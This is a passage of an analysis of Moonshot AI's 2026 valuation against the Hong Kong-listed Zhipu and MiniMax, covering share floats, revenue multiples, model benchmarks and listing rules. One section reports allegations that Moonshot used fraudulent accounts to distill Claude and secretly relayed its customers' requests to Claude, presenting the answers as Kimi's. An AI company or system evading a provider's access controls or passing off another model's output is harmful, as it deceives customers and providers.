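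The two-day rise alone added about $17 billion to MiniMax's value, almost as much as the $18 billion valuation Moonshot was seeking. Bloomberg reported Moonshot's funding talks four days later. Moonshot may have chosen its valuation earlier, but the timing was very favorable.

### Why the shares rose

The usual explanation for the March jump is the craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent. MiniMax announced in January that its models supported OpenClaw, and on 26 February it launched its own version, MaxClaw. Yicai's *Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Overtakes Baidu by Market Cap* cites unnamed industry experts who called the craze the direct cause. GMT Eight's *The “Lobster” Era Brings A Boon For Large Model Companies* (2026) reports that investors had also seen MiniMax's M2.1 model tie with Google's Gemini 3 for first place in the PinchBench ranking.

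The demand was real, but the shares had already at least quadrupled by ten days before MaxClaw came out. MiniMax's value also rose sixfold in less than three months, while its average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was only about three times its 2025 average. Much of the increase must have come from investors paying more for each dollar of sales.

One reason may be that investors had little choice. Lee's *From scarcity to execution* cites the UBS analyst Xiong Wei, who points out that very few developers of large language models are listed anywhere in the world. A fund that wanted to own one had to buy Zhipu or MiniMax. This would explain why the two stocks rose together although their businesses were still so different, but the explanation is hard to test because general enthusiasm for Chinese AI would have had the same effect.

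The small number of shares available to trade probably made the rise much larger. Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares in January, but 25.7 million went to cornerstone investors, institutions that commit to buying before an IPO and agree not to sell for a set period (a lock-up). Zhipu's founders and earlier backers could not sell either. That left 11.7 million shares that could be traded, a free float of about 2.6% of the company.

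At a valuation of $40 billion, this float was worth only about $1 billion. A fund that wanted $100 million of Zhipu had to buy nearly a tenth of the available shares, which would push up the price. Sceptics had little influence on the price, because betting against a share normally means borrowing it first, and there were few to borrow. Moonshot was offering investors about 5% of the company in March, so Zhipu's public price was based on trading in an even smaller part of the company than Moonshot's private price was.

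MiniMax's float was not much bigger. The company sold about 29.2 million shares, and 14 cornerstone investors took HK$2.7 billion worth, according to Yicai's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*. That is about 16 million shares at the offer price, leaving 13 million, or roughly 4% of the company, not counting any extra shares the banks sold.

Two other proposed causes, entry to Stock Connect and entry to the Hang Seng Tech Index, came too late to explain the March prices directly. Stock Connect lets investors in mainland China buy certain Hong Kong shares through their own exchanges, but Zhipu was not due to join it until June, and MiniMax joined only on 6 August. The Hang Seng Tech Index tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, and funds that copy it have to buy the shares of any company that joins, but Zhipu and MiniMax did not join until 8 June.

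Investors may have bought early in the hope of selling to these later buyers. They did so in May. On the 22nd, Zhipu rose 26% and MiniMax nearly 17% after a report that both were likely to enter the index, according to Investing.com's *China AI majors Zhipu, Minimax surge* (2026). GMT Eight's *AI Leaders Zhipu and MiniMax Set to Reshape Hang Seng Tech* estimates that index funds would have to buy $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion of the two companies' shares. If half of that went to Zhipu, the funds would need between 20% and 30% of its free float at late-May prices.

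Buying by mainland investors had a less consistent effect. MiniMax's shares rose as much as 22.8% on the day it joined Stock Connect, as Caixin Global's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026) reports. But over three days in mid-November, mainland investors bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold, and the price fell by a fifth.

### How listed prices affect private ones

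When shares in similar companies have just listed and risen sixfold, a private investor can expect to make more by selling after a listing, and so can afford to pay more now. The company's founder can make the same calculation and ask for a higher price. Investors who couldn't get enough Zhipu or MiniMax shares could also turn to Moonshot. In its March story on Moonshot's listing plans, which China Daily carried, Bloomberg described the company as raising private money by "leveraging growing investor appetite for its publicly traded peers".

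MiniMax was an especially tempting comparison because private investors had valued it and Moonshot almost equally only months before. By 26 March MiniMax was worth more than nine times its last private valuation, while Moonshot was asking for about four times its own. By this comparison, $18 billion was a large discount, and a buyer who thought Moonshot would list at even half MiniMax's value could expect a small profit.

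The discount was reasonable because MiniMax had audited accounts and higher sales, and its shareholders could sell at least some of their shares on an exchange. The comparison also doesn't show whether MiniMax itself was worth $40 billion.

### Moonshot at its rivals' multiples

A more careful investor would have compared sales as well. The method is to apply a listed rival's revenue multiple to Moonshot's sales.

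MiniMax's value of $40 billion was about 267 times its February ARR of $150 million. At the same multiple, Moonshot, with ARR of $100 million, would be worth $26.7 billion. At $18 billion, it was about a third cheaper than MiniMax relative to ARR.

But the answer depends heavily on the date and the measure of sales. The table's figure for Moonshot's 2025 revenue is a rough upper limit inferred from what Bloomberg's source said about Kimi Claw, and that limit may be too low.

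| Rival's value and sales | Multiple | Moonshot's sales | Implied value of Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, $40 billion; 2025 revenue | 381 | 2025 revenue: $8.3 million | $3.2 billion |
| MiniMax, $40 billion; 2025 revenue | 506 | 2025 revenue: $8.3 million | $4.2 billion |
| MiniMax on 2 March, $30 billion; February ARR | 200 | March ARR: $100 million | $20 billion |
| MiniMax on 26 March, $40 billion; February ARR | 267 | March ARR: $100 million | $26.7 billion |
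| MiniMax on 11 March, $45 billion; February ARR | 300 | March ARR: $100 million | $30 billion |
| Zhipu, $40 billion; 2025 revenue | 381 | March ARR: $100 million | $38 billion |
| MiniMax, $40 billion; 2025 revenue | 506 | March ARR: $100 million | $51 billion |

The last two rows mistakenly divide the rival's value by last year's revenue but multiply the result by Moonshot's current rate of sales, which makes any fast-growing company look cheap. An adviser selling Moonshot's shares would have had good reason to prefer these figures.

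The rows that compare ARR with ARR are the most sensible, but their valuations of Moonshot still differ by $10 billion because MiniMax's share price moved so much in nine days. The ARR figures are also imprecise. MiniMax's ARR "passed $150 million" in February and could have reached $180 million by late March, which would make the multiple on 26 March 222 and Moonshot's value $22 billion.

The method also assumes that Moonshot would grow as fast as MiniMax and have margins as high. It relies on MiniMax's share price, which a tiny free float had probably raised. If a shortage of shares accounted for part of MiniMax's $40 billion market value, Moonshot could not count on the same premium when it listed, particularly since its listing would give investors another company to buy.

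### The end of the lock-ups

The lock-ups on cornerstone investors' shares ended on 8 July for Zhipu and 9 July for MiniMax. Zhipu's free float was set to more than triple overnight. The shares released in the two companies were worth $11.5 billion in total, according to *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026).

Both prices fell well before then. From 29 May to 12 June, Zhipu dropped 45% from its high and MiniMax 53%, according to Caixin Global's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). The fall is consistent with investors selling ahead of the new supply, but other events may also have contributed. Technology shares in Hong Kong were falling generally in the same fortnight, and SpaceX was about to go public, which gave investors somewhere else to put their money. MiniMax was also following Zhipu in seeking a second listing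 on the mainland, where both planned to sell more shares, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). In June, MiniMax halved the price of its main model, M3.

Lee, writing after this drop, suggested that investors had stopped paying extra for scarcity and begun to ask about revenue and costs. That was premature for Zhipu, whose shares nearly tripled in the next ten days to a record HK$2,980 on 22 June, barely two weeks before its lock-up ended. The company was briefly worth HK$1.33 trillion, or about $170 billion.

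Zhipu's shares rose 13% when the lock-up ended. Most of its cornerstone investors had promised to keep their shares, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). As a result, far fewer shares reached the market than the rules allowed, which makes this episode a poor test of whether a larger float lowers the price.

A bigger test is due in January 2027, when shares equal to as much as 40% of Zhipu's capital become tradable, according to TMTPost's *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing*.

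The companies themselves were quick to sell. Zhipu's $4 billion share sale came within days, according to its lawyers, Linklaters (2026). MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about $2 billion), including HK$9.54 billion from 35.6 million new shares and the rest from bonds that holders can convert into shares, according to Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*. The new shares work out at HK$268 each, 80% below the March peak of HK$1,330. A company sells shares so far below their recent price only if it badly wants the cash or doubts that the old price will return.

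### How Zhipu and MiniMax parted

The table covers both companies from their listings onward. Where no source gives a market value, it is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, converted at about HK$7.8 to the dollar. The September values are 2025 revenue multiplied by the price-to-sales ratios Yang gives, 577 for Zhipu and 175 for MiniMax.

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu share price | Zhipu value | MiniMax share price | MiniMax value |
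|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, offer price | HK$116.20 | $6.55 billion | HK$165 | $6.5 billion |
| January, first close | HK$131.50 | $7.4 billion | HK$345 | $13.5 billion |
| 26 March | – | $40 billion | – | $40 billion |
| 29 May | HK$1,993 (day's high) | $112 billion | HK$840 | $34 billion |
| 12 June | HK$1,097 | $62 billion | HK$396 | $16 billion |
| 22 June | HK$2,980 (day's high) | $170 billion | – | – |
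| September | – | $61 billion | – | $14 billion |
| 22 October | HK$460.80 | $26 billion or more | HK$160.70 | $7.3 billion |
| 25 November | – | – | HK$87.40 | $3.9 billion |

Zhipu and MiniMax were worth the same in late March, but by September Zhipu was worth more than four times as much. The most convincing explanation is that Zhipu could raise its prices while MiniMax had to cut them. Zhipu's customers were mostly businesses using its models to write software, and they kept buying as it raised prices. iFeng's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) reports that MiniMax faced cheap new models at home and price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic abroad. Caixin's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) gives another reason, that MiniMax had gone a long time without releasing a highly capable model.

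Both companies' shares fell sharply in October, as technology shares dropped around the world and a new model that MiniMax released on the 19th disappointed investors. On 22 October MiniMax's shares closed below their offer price for the first time. Zhipu's lost 7% the same day, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026). Zhipu's shares had fallen about 85% from their June record, nearly as far as MiniMax's had from their own peak, but were still worth four times their offer price.

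MiniMax's shares closed at their lowest price, HK$87.40, on 25 November, according to Securities Times's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*. That was about a quarter below what private investors paid per share in August 2025. The company's total value was also lower than in that last private round, even though it had since raised more than $2.5 billion.

MiniMax's shares then recovered some ground, rising more than 19% on 3 December, according to Ma (2026), in *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*. That evening the company released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, which it had adapted to run on Chinese-made chips at a time when investors were worried about a shortage of computing power. The next day its shares rose as much as 48%, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). They closed up more than 17%, while Zhipu gained just over 2%, according to Eastmoney's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*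 (2026). The 3 December gain came before the release, so either investors expected M4 or something else lifted the shares. From November's low, the two days' gains alone would put MiniMax above HK$120 a share, a market value of about $5.5 billion.

### Using either company as a yardstick in March

MiniMax's cornerstone investors and some of its earlier shareholders could not sell their shares until July, when the company was selling new ones at about a quarter of the late-March price. Moonshot's investors would face a similar wait after a listing that was still months away. Their returns would therefore depend on the likely price of such companies in 2027, and MiniMax's share price in March 2026 was weak evidence of that for anyone using it to value Moonshot.

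MiniMax's later share prices imply a very different valuation for Moonshot. On 22 October, investors valued MiniMax at about nine times its August ARR, which a Caixin headline put at $800 million. At the same multiple, Moonshot's August ARR of $1 billion would have made it worth $9 billion, compared with the $50 billion valuation it was then seeking.

In October investors still valued Zhipu at about 90 times its annualized first-half revenue, compared with about 30 times for MiniMax. Even after its fall, Zhipu was worth more than $18 billion. It was probably the better match for Moonshot, which by mid-2026 also earned most of its money from businesses using its models and could charge them high prices. The comparison with Zhipu makes Moonshot's March valuation look much less extravagant than MiniMax's collapse would suggest, though it does little to support the $50 billion figure.

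In March, however, an investor had little reason to prefer Zhipu. The market valued Zhipu and MiniMax equally, and MiniMax's business looked more like Moonshot's. MiniMax lost about 90% of its value over the next eight months.

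## Tests of Kimi models and the accusations of copying

MiniMax's shares fell partly because the company had gone too long without a highly capable new model. Moonshot's valuation also depended on its models, which in March 2026 were the easiest part of the company to check because anyone could download and test them.

### What investors could know in March 2026

Moonshot was selling K2.5, which can split a job among up to 100 sub-agents that take up to 1,500 steps between them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a research survey, describes how Moonshot trained it, drawing on K2.5's technical report. The model attempted many tasks, and training strengthened whatever earned a high score. The score had three parts:

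Reward = performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finishing

The two λs set how much extra credit the model got for dividing up the work and for finishing it. Moonshot phased this credit out, presumably because a model that always earned credit for delegating would delegate jobs it could do faster alone. The survey found no other company that had documented such training as openly. But the figures of 100 and 1,500 come from Moonshot and describe the size of the team, not the quality of its work.

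The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also published an evaluation of K2.5's predecessor, K2 Thinking, in December 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 are closed.

| Test | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
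|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
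| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In mathematics it was close to GPT-5 or ahead of it. It was weaker in software engineering, the work that business customers mostly pay for. There it trailed an Anthropic model about six months older and beat DeepSeek by only 1.4 points.

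Commercial testers ranked Kimi K2 Thinking differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked it second in the world behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). Vals AI ranks it 26th of 34 on its main index, with a score of 51%, according to its *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Some of the difference is probably due to newer models joining the list after November. The choice of tasks also matters, since Vals AI ranks the model 8th of 41 on questions about court cases but 61st of 101 on a programming test.

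CAISI also found that K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Yet Yang credited K2 Thinking with nearly quadrupling Moonshot's overseas revenue. Downloads were a poor guide to sales because API customers don't need to download the model.

An investor in March could reasonably conclude that Moonshot was among the best Chinese developers and some months behind the best American ones. The tests gave little reason to expect that the company would stay ahead of DeepSeek or Zhipu.

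### How long K3's lead lasted

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, then tested K3's hacking ability, which governments watch closely and which also requires programming skill. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% on it and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The hardest level requires running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The American models managed this in 20 of 41 tasks and K3 in none.

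In a second test, the models attacked a simulated company network in a fixed series of steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed American models, according to the technology news site TechInformed. GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model at such work as of June, so K3 took the lead among open-weight models.

Zhipu retook the lead by the end of September, after K3 had held it for less than eleven weeks. The US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent, called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, according to a report by two House committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

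Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The Next Web reported that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33% on that test. K3's similar score on ExploitBench suggests that this was the same test. If so, Moonshot had passed the summer average for American models in about three months. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, the day MiniMax released M4.

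### What a lead of a few months is worth

At August's level of sales, a model that leads for half a year doesn't earn enough to pay for its successor. At Zhipu's API margin, those sales would leave Moonshot about $125 million in six months, well short of the roughly $300 million each of its listed rivals spent on research. To cover that much research at the same margin, Moonshot would need ARR of $2.4 billion, somewhat more than its target for December. A margin of 40%, which K3's higher prices might allow, would lower the required ARR to $1.5 billion.

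Investors who paid the March price were therefore betting on a series of models. Moonshot's record supports that bet better than any single test result. It released a significant model about every three months from November 2025 to October 2026, and it regained a lead it had lost. Its ARR also tripled between March and June 2026, before K3 existed, so customers were evidently willing to pay for a model that was merely good and cheap.

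Customers can switch models easily, which helped Moonshot win them quickly but also lets rivals win them back. Companies that have built a model deep into their products are slower to leave, and the House chairmen write that replacing one can take months of work. But those companies often run the free weights themselves and pay Moonshot little. Frequent releases can therefore justify expecting several more years of income, but not at high prices, because Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek can release new models as often.

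### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations

Nineteen days before Bloomberg reported the $18 billion talks, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and of using the answers to improve Kimi. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also accuses DeepSeek and MiniMax, and puts the total for the three companies at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published its story on the accusation.

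Anthropic made a second, more serious accusation on 10 September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It also allegedly saved some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

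The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts. Because the periods differ so much, daily averages make the companies easier to compare. These averages assume activity throughout each period.

| Company | Period in which Anthropic counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | 13 million | – |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | 150,000 | – |
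| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September. It had complained about Chinese companies in general in a February letter to the House committee on China, which Computer Weekly reported, but this time it named Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning across 4,000 accounts and began blocking them in July (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). It attributed the attempts to "actors linked to" Moonshot, which is a weaker claim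 than accusing the company itself. The number is much smaller than Anthropic's, though it counts only attempts to extract reasoning.

In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In its September report, Anthropic said that Moonshot had mainly targeted Opus, a less powerful model, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. Fable 5 had also come out just five weeks before K3. Moonshot could have used some of its answers late in K3's training, but there is much less public evidence for Kratsios's claim than for Anthropic's.

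### What a company's own logs can prove

Anthropic's logs can show which accounts sent which requests and when, but linking those accounts to Moonshot requires further evidence. In February, Anthropic made the link by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the metadata. The requests came through resellers that mix traffic from many customers, and Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The totals for each company are therefore less certain than the combined total.

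Anthropic's logs don't cover what happens to Claude's answers after they leave its servers. Any training happens on Moonshot's computers, which Anthropic can't see. Its September evidence is somewhat better on this point, because later requests contained material from Claude's earlier answers, so somebody had saved it. Anthropic can still only infer how much of that material went into which Kimi model.

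Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, and Anthropic used its February accusation to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Those interests are a reason to want the underlying data, but the two companies reached similar conclusions from separate records. The NSA, FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also named Moonshot among six Chinese companies in a September advisory, which eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises. The advisory isn't fully independent, because the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' data. Moonshot probably did collect Claude's answers on a large scale.

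The allegation about rerouted customers also raises doubt about the tests, because a tester who sent questions to Moonshot's servers, as Vals AI did for K2 Thinking, could have been grading Claude's answers. However, Anthropic says the activity it counted took place from May to July 2026, well after the tests that investors could see in March. Testers can also rule this out by running the downloaded weights on their own machines.

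Rerouting also would not have inflated Moonshot's revenue much. The documented case involved about 30,000 requests a day. At a generous 10 cents each, they would bring in about $1.1 million a year, compared with ARR of $300 million in June.

### How much copying explains

Developers can use a small amount of very good material late in training to teach a model how to reason or use tools. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count would come to about 7 billion tokens, a small amount compared with the trillions used to train large models. Anthropic found in its own experiments that fewer exchanges than these companies had collected could produce significant gains.

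The number of exchanges doesn't track each company's success. In February MiniMax had held nearly four times as many as Moonshot, but by autumn investors were punishing it for its weak models. DeepSeek had held the fewest of the three. Copied answers also can't provide K3's efficient design or the computing power to train it. Distillation probably helped Moonshot catch up faster and more cheaply, but on this evidence it doesn't explain why Moonshot did better than others accused of it.

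The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in hacking, since a model that learns from another's answers will learn less about subjects on which the other model refuses to help. But Anthropic found in experiments that copied reasoning improved a model even in subjects that the copied exchanges barely covered, which is evidence against this explanation. K3.1 Pro's much higher score suggests that whatever held K3 back was easy to fix.

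Moonshot's defenders can point out that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over permission. Thinking Machines did much the same with K2.5's outputs, but Moonshot had released that model for others to use. Fortune asked in February where standard industry practice begins, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, notes that it is difficult to determine who owns the data in AI systems.

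If most Chinese developers distill American models, the practice gives Moonshot no lasting advantage over them and leaves them all vulnerable to efforts to block it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, links the practice to China's shortage of computing power. Anthropic now demands proof of identity from suspicious accounts and hides more of Claude's reasoning. If such measures work, Moonshot will have to spend more on computing to improve Kimi at the same rate. An investor relying on a long series of good models should allow for that cost.

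### The replies from Beijing

In September China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). A foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress in AI to its own work and to open cooperation.

Less than two weeks later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies, citing people with knowledge of the matter. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a summary of press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, said the regulator's staff visited the companies' offices and questioned executives to find out how much data had leaked. The rerouted requests Anthropic described included surveillance footage from a user it linked to the Chinese military and live passwords from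 an engineer at a state-owned company.

The regulator was concerned that this data had reached an American company, not that Moonshot had copied Claude. Stan (2026) points out in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's much larger campaign was not the focus. That makes sense, because Anthropic had not accused Alibaba of forwarding its customers' requests. An investigation isn't a finding of guilt, but the regulator, unlike Anthropic, can inspect Moonshot's servers. The investigation may also threaten Moonshot more than the American complaints do, because the company needs Beijing's approval to list.

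### Pressure from Congress on American customers

In April 2026, a month after the $18 billion talks began, two House committees started investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. DoorDash and Cursor had both used Kimi.

The chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released their report on 20 November with a press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. The chairmen are eager to reduce demand for models such as Moonshot's, but their report officially confirms that demand.

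The chairmen compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after official warnings in 2012. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

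The recommendations have no legal force, and the investigation hadn't visibly hurt sales. Moonshot's ARR rose fivefold between April and August, while the investigation was under way, and DoorDash was still using Kimi openly in July. But large companies tend to drop a supplier before a law requires them to, especially if they also sell to the government.

A ban would deprive Moonshot only of income from American customers, namely API sales and the fees it wants from American cloud companies under K3's licence. The chairmen single out this kind of licence as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.

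Moonshot's overseas sales also depend on Beijing. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Most of Moonshot's new users after K3's release were abroad, so either government could cut off much of the growth that investors were paying for.

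## Listing rules and Moonshot's progress towards an IPO

Beijing also has a say in whether Moonshot can list. When Moonshot first talked to banks in March 2026, its parent company was in the Cayman Islands, and Chinese regulators had just begun telling companies with offshore parents to move their ownership back to China. Moonshot spent the rest of the year doing that. By early December it had reportedly applied to list on the Hong Kong exchange and was closing the Cayman company, but it hadn't published a prospectus.

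### The steps between an application and a listing

A mainland business that wants to list in Hong Kong has to satisfy regulators in both Hong Kong and the mainland. The mainland regulator is the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), whose *Trial Administrative Measures of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing by Domestic Companies* took effect in March 2023. A company must send the CSRC its documents within three working days of applying to list abroad. Listing through an offshore parent does not avoid this requirement, because Article 15 also covers foreign companies that get at least half of their revenue, profit or assets from mainland businesses and operate mainly on the mainland.

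The CSRC calls the process a filing, not an approval, and allows itself 20 working days once the documents are complete. In practice it can take months, because the 20 days exclude time the company spends answering questions and time the CSRC spends consulting other ministries. The Hong Kong exchange won't hold its hearing until the CSRC has issued a notice, so the CSRC can block a listing by not issuing one.

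Rule 8.05 of the Hong Kong exchange's Listing Rules offers three ordinary ways to qualify for a listing. One requires profits of at least HK$80 million over three years, and the other two require revenue of at least HK$500 million ($64 million) in the latest audited year. Moonshot makes losses, and its 2025 revenue was probably far below HK$500 million.

Companies like Moonshot can use Chapter 18C, which the Hong Kong exchange added in 2023 for "specialist technology" businesses, including AI developers. It has no profit test, but it divides applicants into two categories by revenue and sets stricter conditions for those with less revenue.

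| Requirement | Commercial Company | Pre-Commercial Company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the latest audited year | At least HK$250 million ($32 million) | No minimum, but a credible plan to reach HK$250 million |
| Expected value at listing (until August 2027) | HK$4 billion ($0.5 billion) | HK$8 billion ($1 billion) |
| Research as a share of operating spending | 15% | 50%, or 30% if revenue is at least HK$150 million |
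| Founders' lock-up | 12 months | 24 months |
| Lock-up for the main early outside investors | 6 months | 12 months |

Moonshot would easily meet the valuation requirement and almost certainly the research spending requirement. Its category depends on its 2025 revenue. If that was below about $8 million, as Bloomberg's source on Kimi Claw implied, Moonshot would list as a Pre-Commercial Company despite its $1 billion of ARR in August. Yang Zhilin would then have to keep his shares for two years. MiniMax also listed as a Pre-Commercial Company, but the exchange later reclassified it as a Commercial Company, which can shorten the lock-ups.

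Since May 2025, specialist technology companies have also been able to apply confidentially through the exchange's Technology Enterprises Channel. They publish nothing until after their hearing, whereas an ordinary applicant's draft prospectus appears on the exchange's website straight away. They can also ask the CSRC to delay publishing its side of the process. Moonshot's application could therefore be well advanced without leaving any public trace.

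After receiving an application, the exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission send the company written questions. They aim to finish their part of the review within 40 business days if the documents are in good order. An application lapses after six months, so if Moonshot applied around 1 September, it would have to renew in early March 2027 unless it had listed by then.

The exchange's Listing Committee then holds a hearing on the application. A company that passes publishes a near-final prospectus, which gives outsiders their first look at the accounts if the company applied confidentially. Zhipu and MiniMax each began trading about three weeks after publishing theirs. During those weeks, banks collect orders from institutions, and the public applies for a smaller portion of the shares. The company and its banks then set the price, and trading starts a few days later. Chapter 18C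 reserves at least half of the shares for independent professional investors, so that people connected to the company can't set the price among themselves.

Rule 8.06 gives Moonshot a reason to wait for 2027, because the audited accounts in a prospectus can't be more than six months old. With accounts to June 2026, Moonshot would have to issue its prospectus by the end of December, and investors would see only sales from before K3. A prospectus issued a few weeks later, in the first quarter of 2027, would normally include accounts to September, which would cover the first two and a half months of K3's sales and make the company look several times larger.

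### Why a Beijing company had a Cayman parent

In a red-chip structure, a holding company outside mainland China either owns a mainland business directly or controls it by contract. A business controlled by contract is called a variable interest entity, or VIE. The table shows the chain from investors to the business in each case, and in the arrangement Moonshot is moving to.

| Structure | Chain from investors to the business |
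|---|---|
| Red chip with a VIE | Investors → own a Cayman company → which owns a Hong Kong company → which owns a mainland subsidiary → which has contracts with the operating company, whose registered owners are Chinese citizens |
| Red chip with direct ownership | Investors → own a Cayman company → which owns a Hong Kong company → which owns the operating company |
| Mainland company with H shares | Investors → own the operating company |

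H shares are the Hong Kong-traded shares of a company incorporated on the mainland.

Chinese start-ups set up offshore parent companies mainly because their early investors invested in dollars. A venture fund can buy preferred shares in a Cayman company under familiar law and later sell them without moving money through China's currency controls. The Cayman company can also list in New York or Hong Kong.

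The contracts also worked around China's 50% cap on foreign ownership in many internet services. A chatbot or website usually needs a licence in one of these restricted categories. With a VIE, Chinese citizens own the licensed company on paper, while contracts pass its profits and control to the offshore parent.

Yang owned almost 79% of Moonshot's mainland company in April 2026, while investors had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). Those investors owned a company that had contracts with the business that made Kimi, but not the business itself. If the founder of a VIE stopped honouring the contracts, the investors would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to avoid a Chinese ownership limit.

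### How MiniMax kept its Cayman parent

MiniMax had the same problem in early 2025. Its apps needed an internet licence, which a company called Shanghai MiniMax held. Founder Yan Junjie and an employee were that company's registered owners, but the group controlled it by contract.

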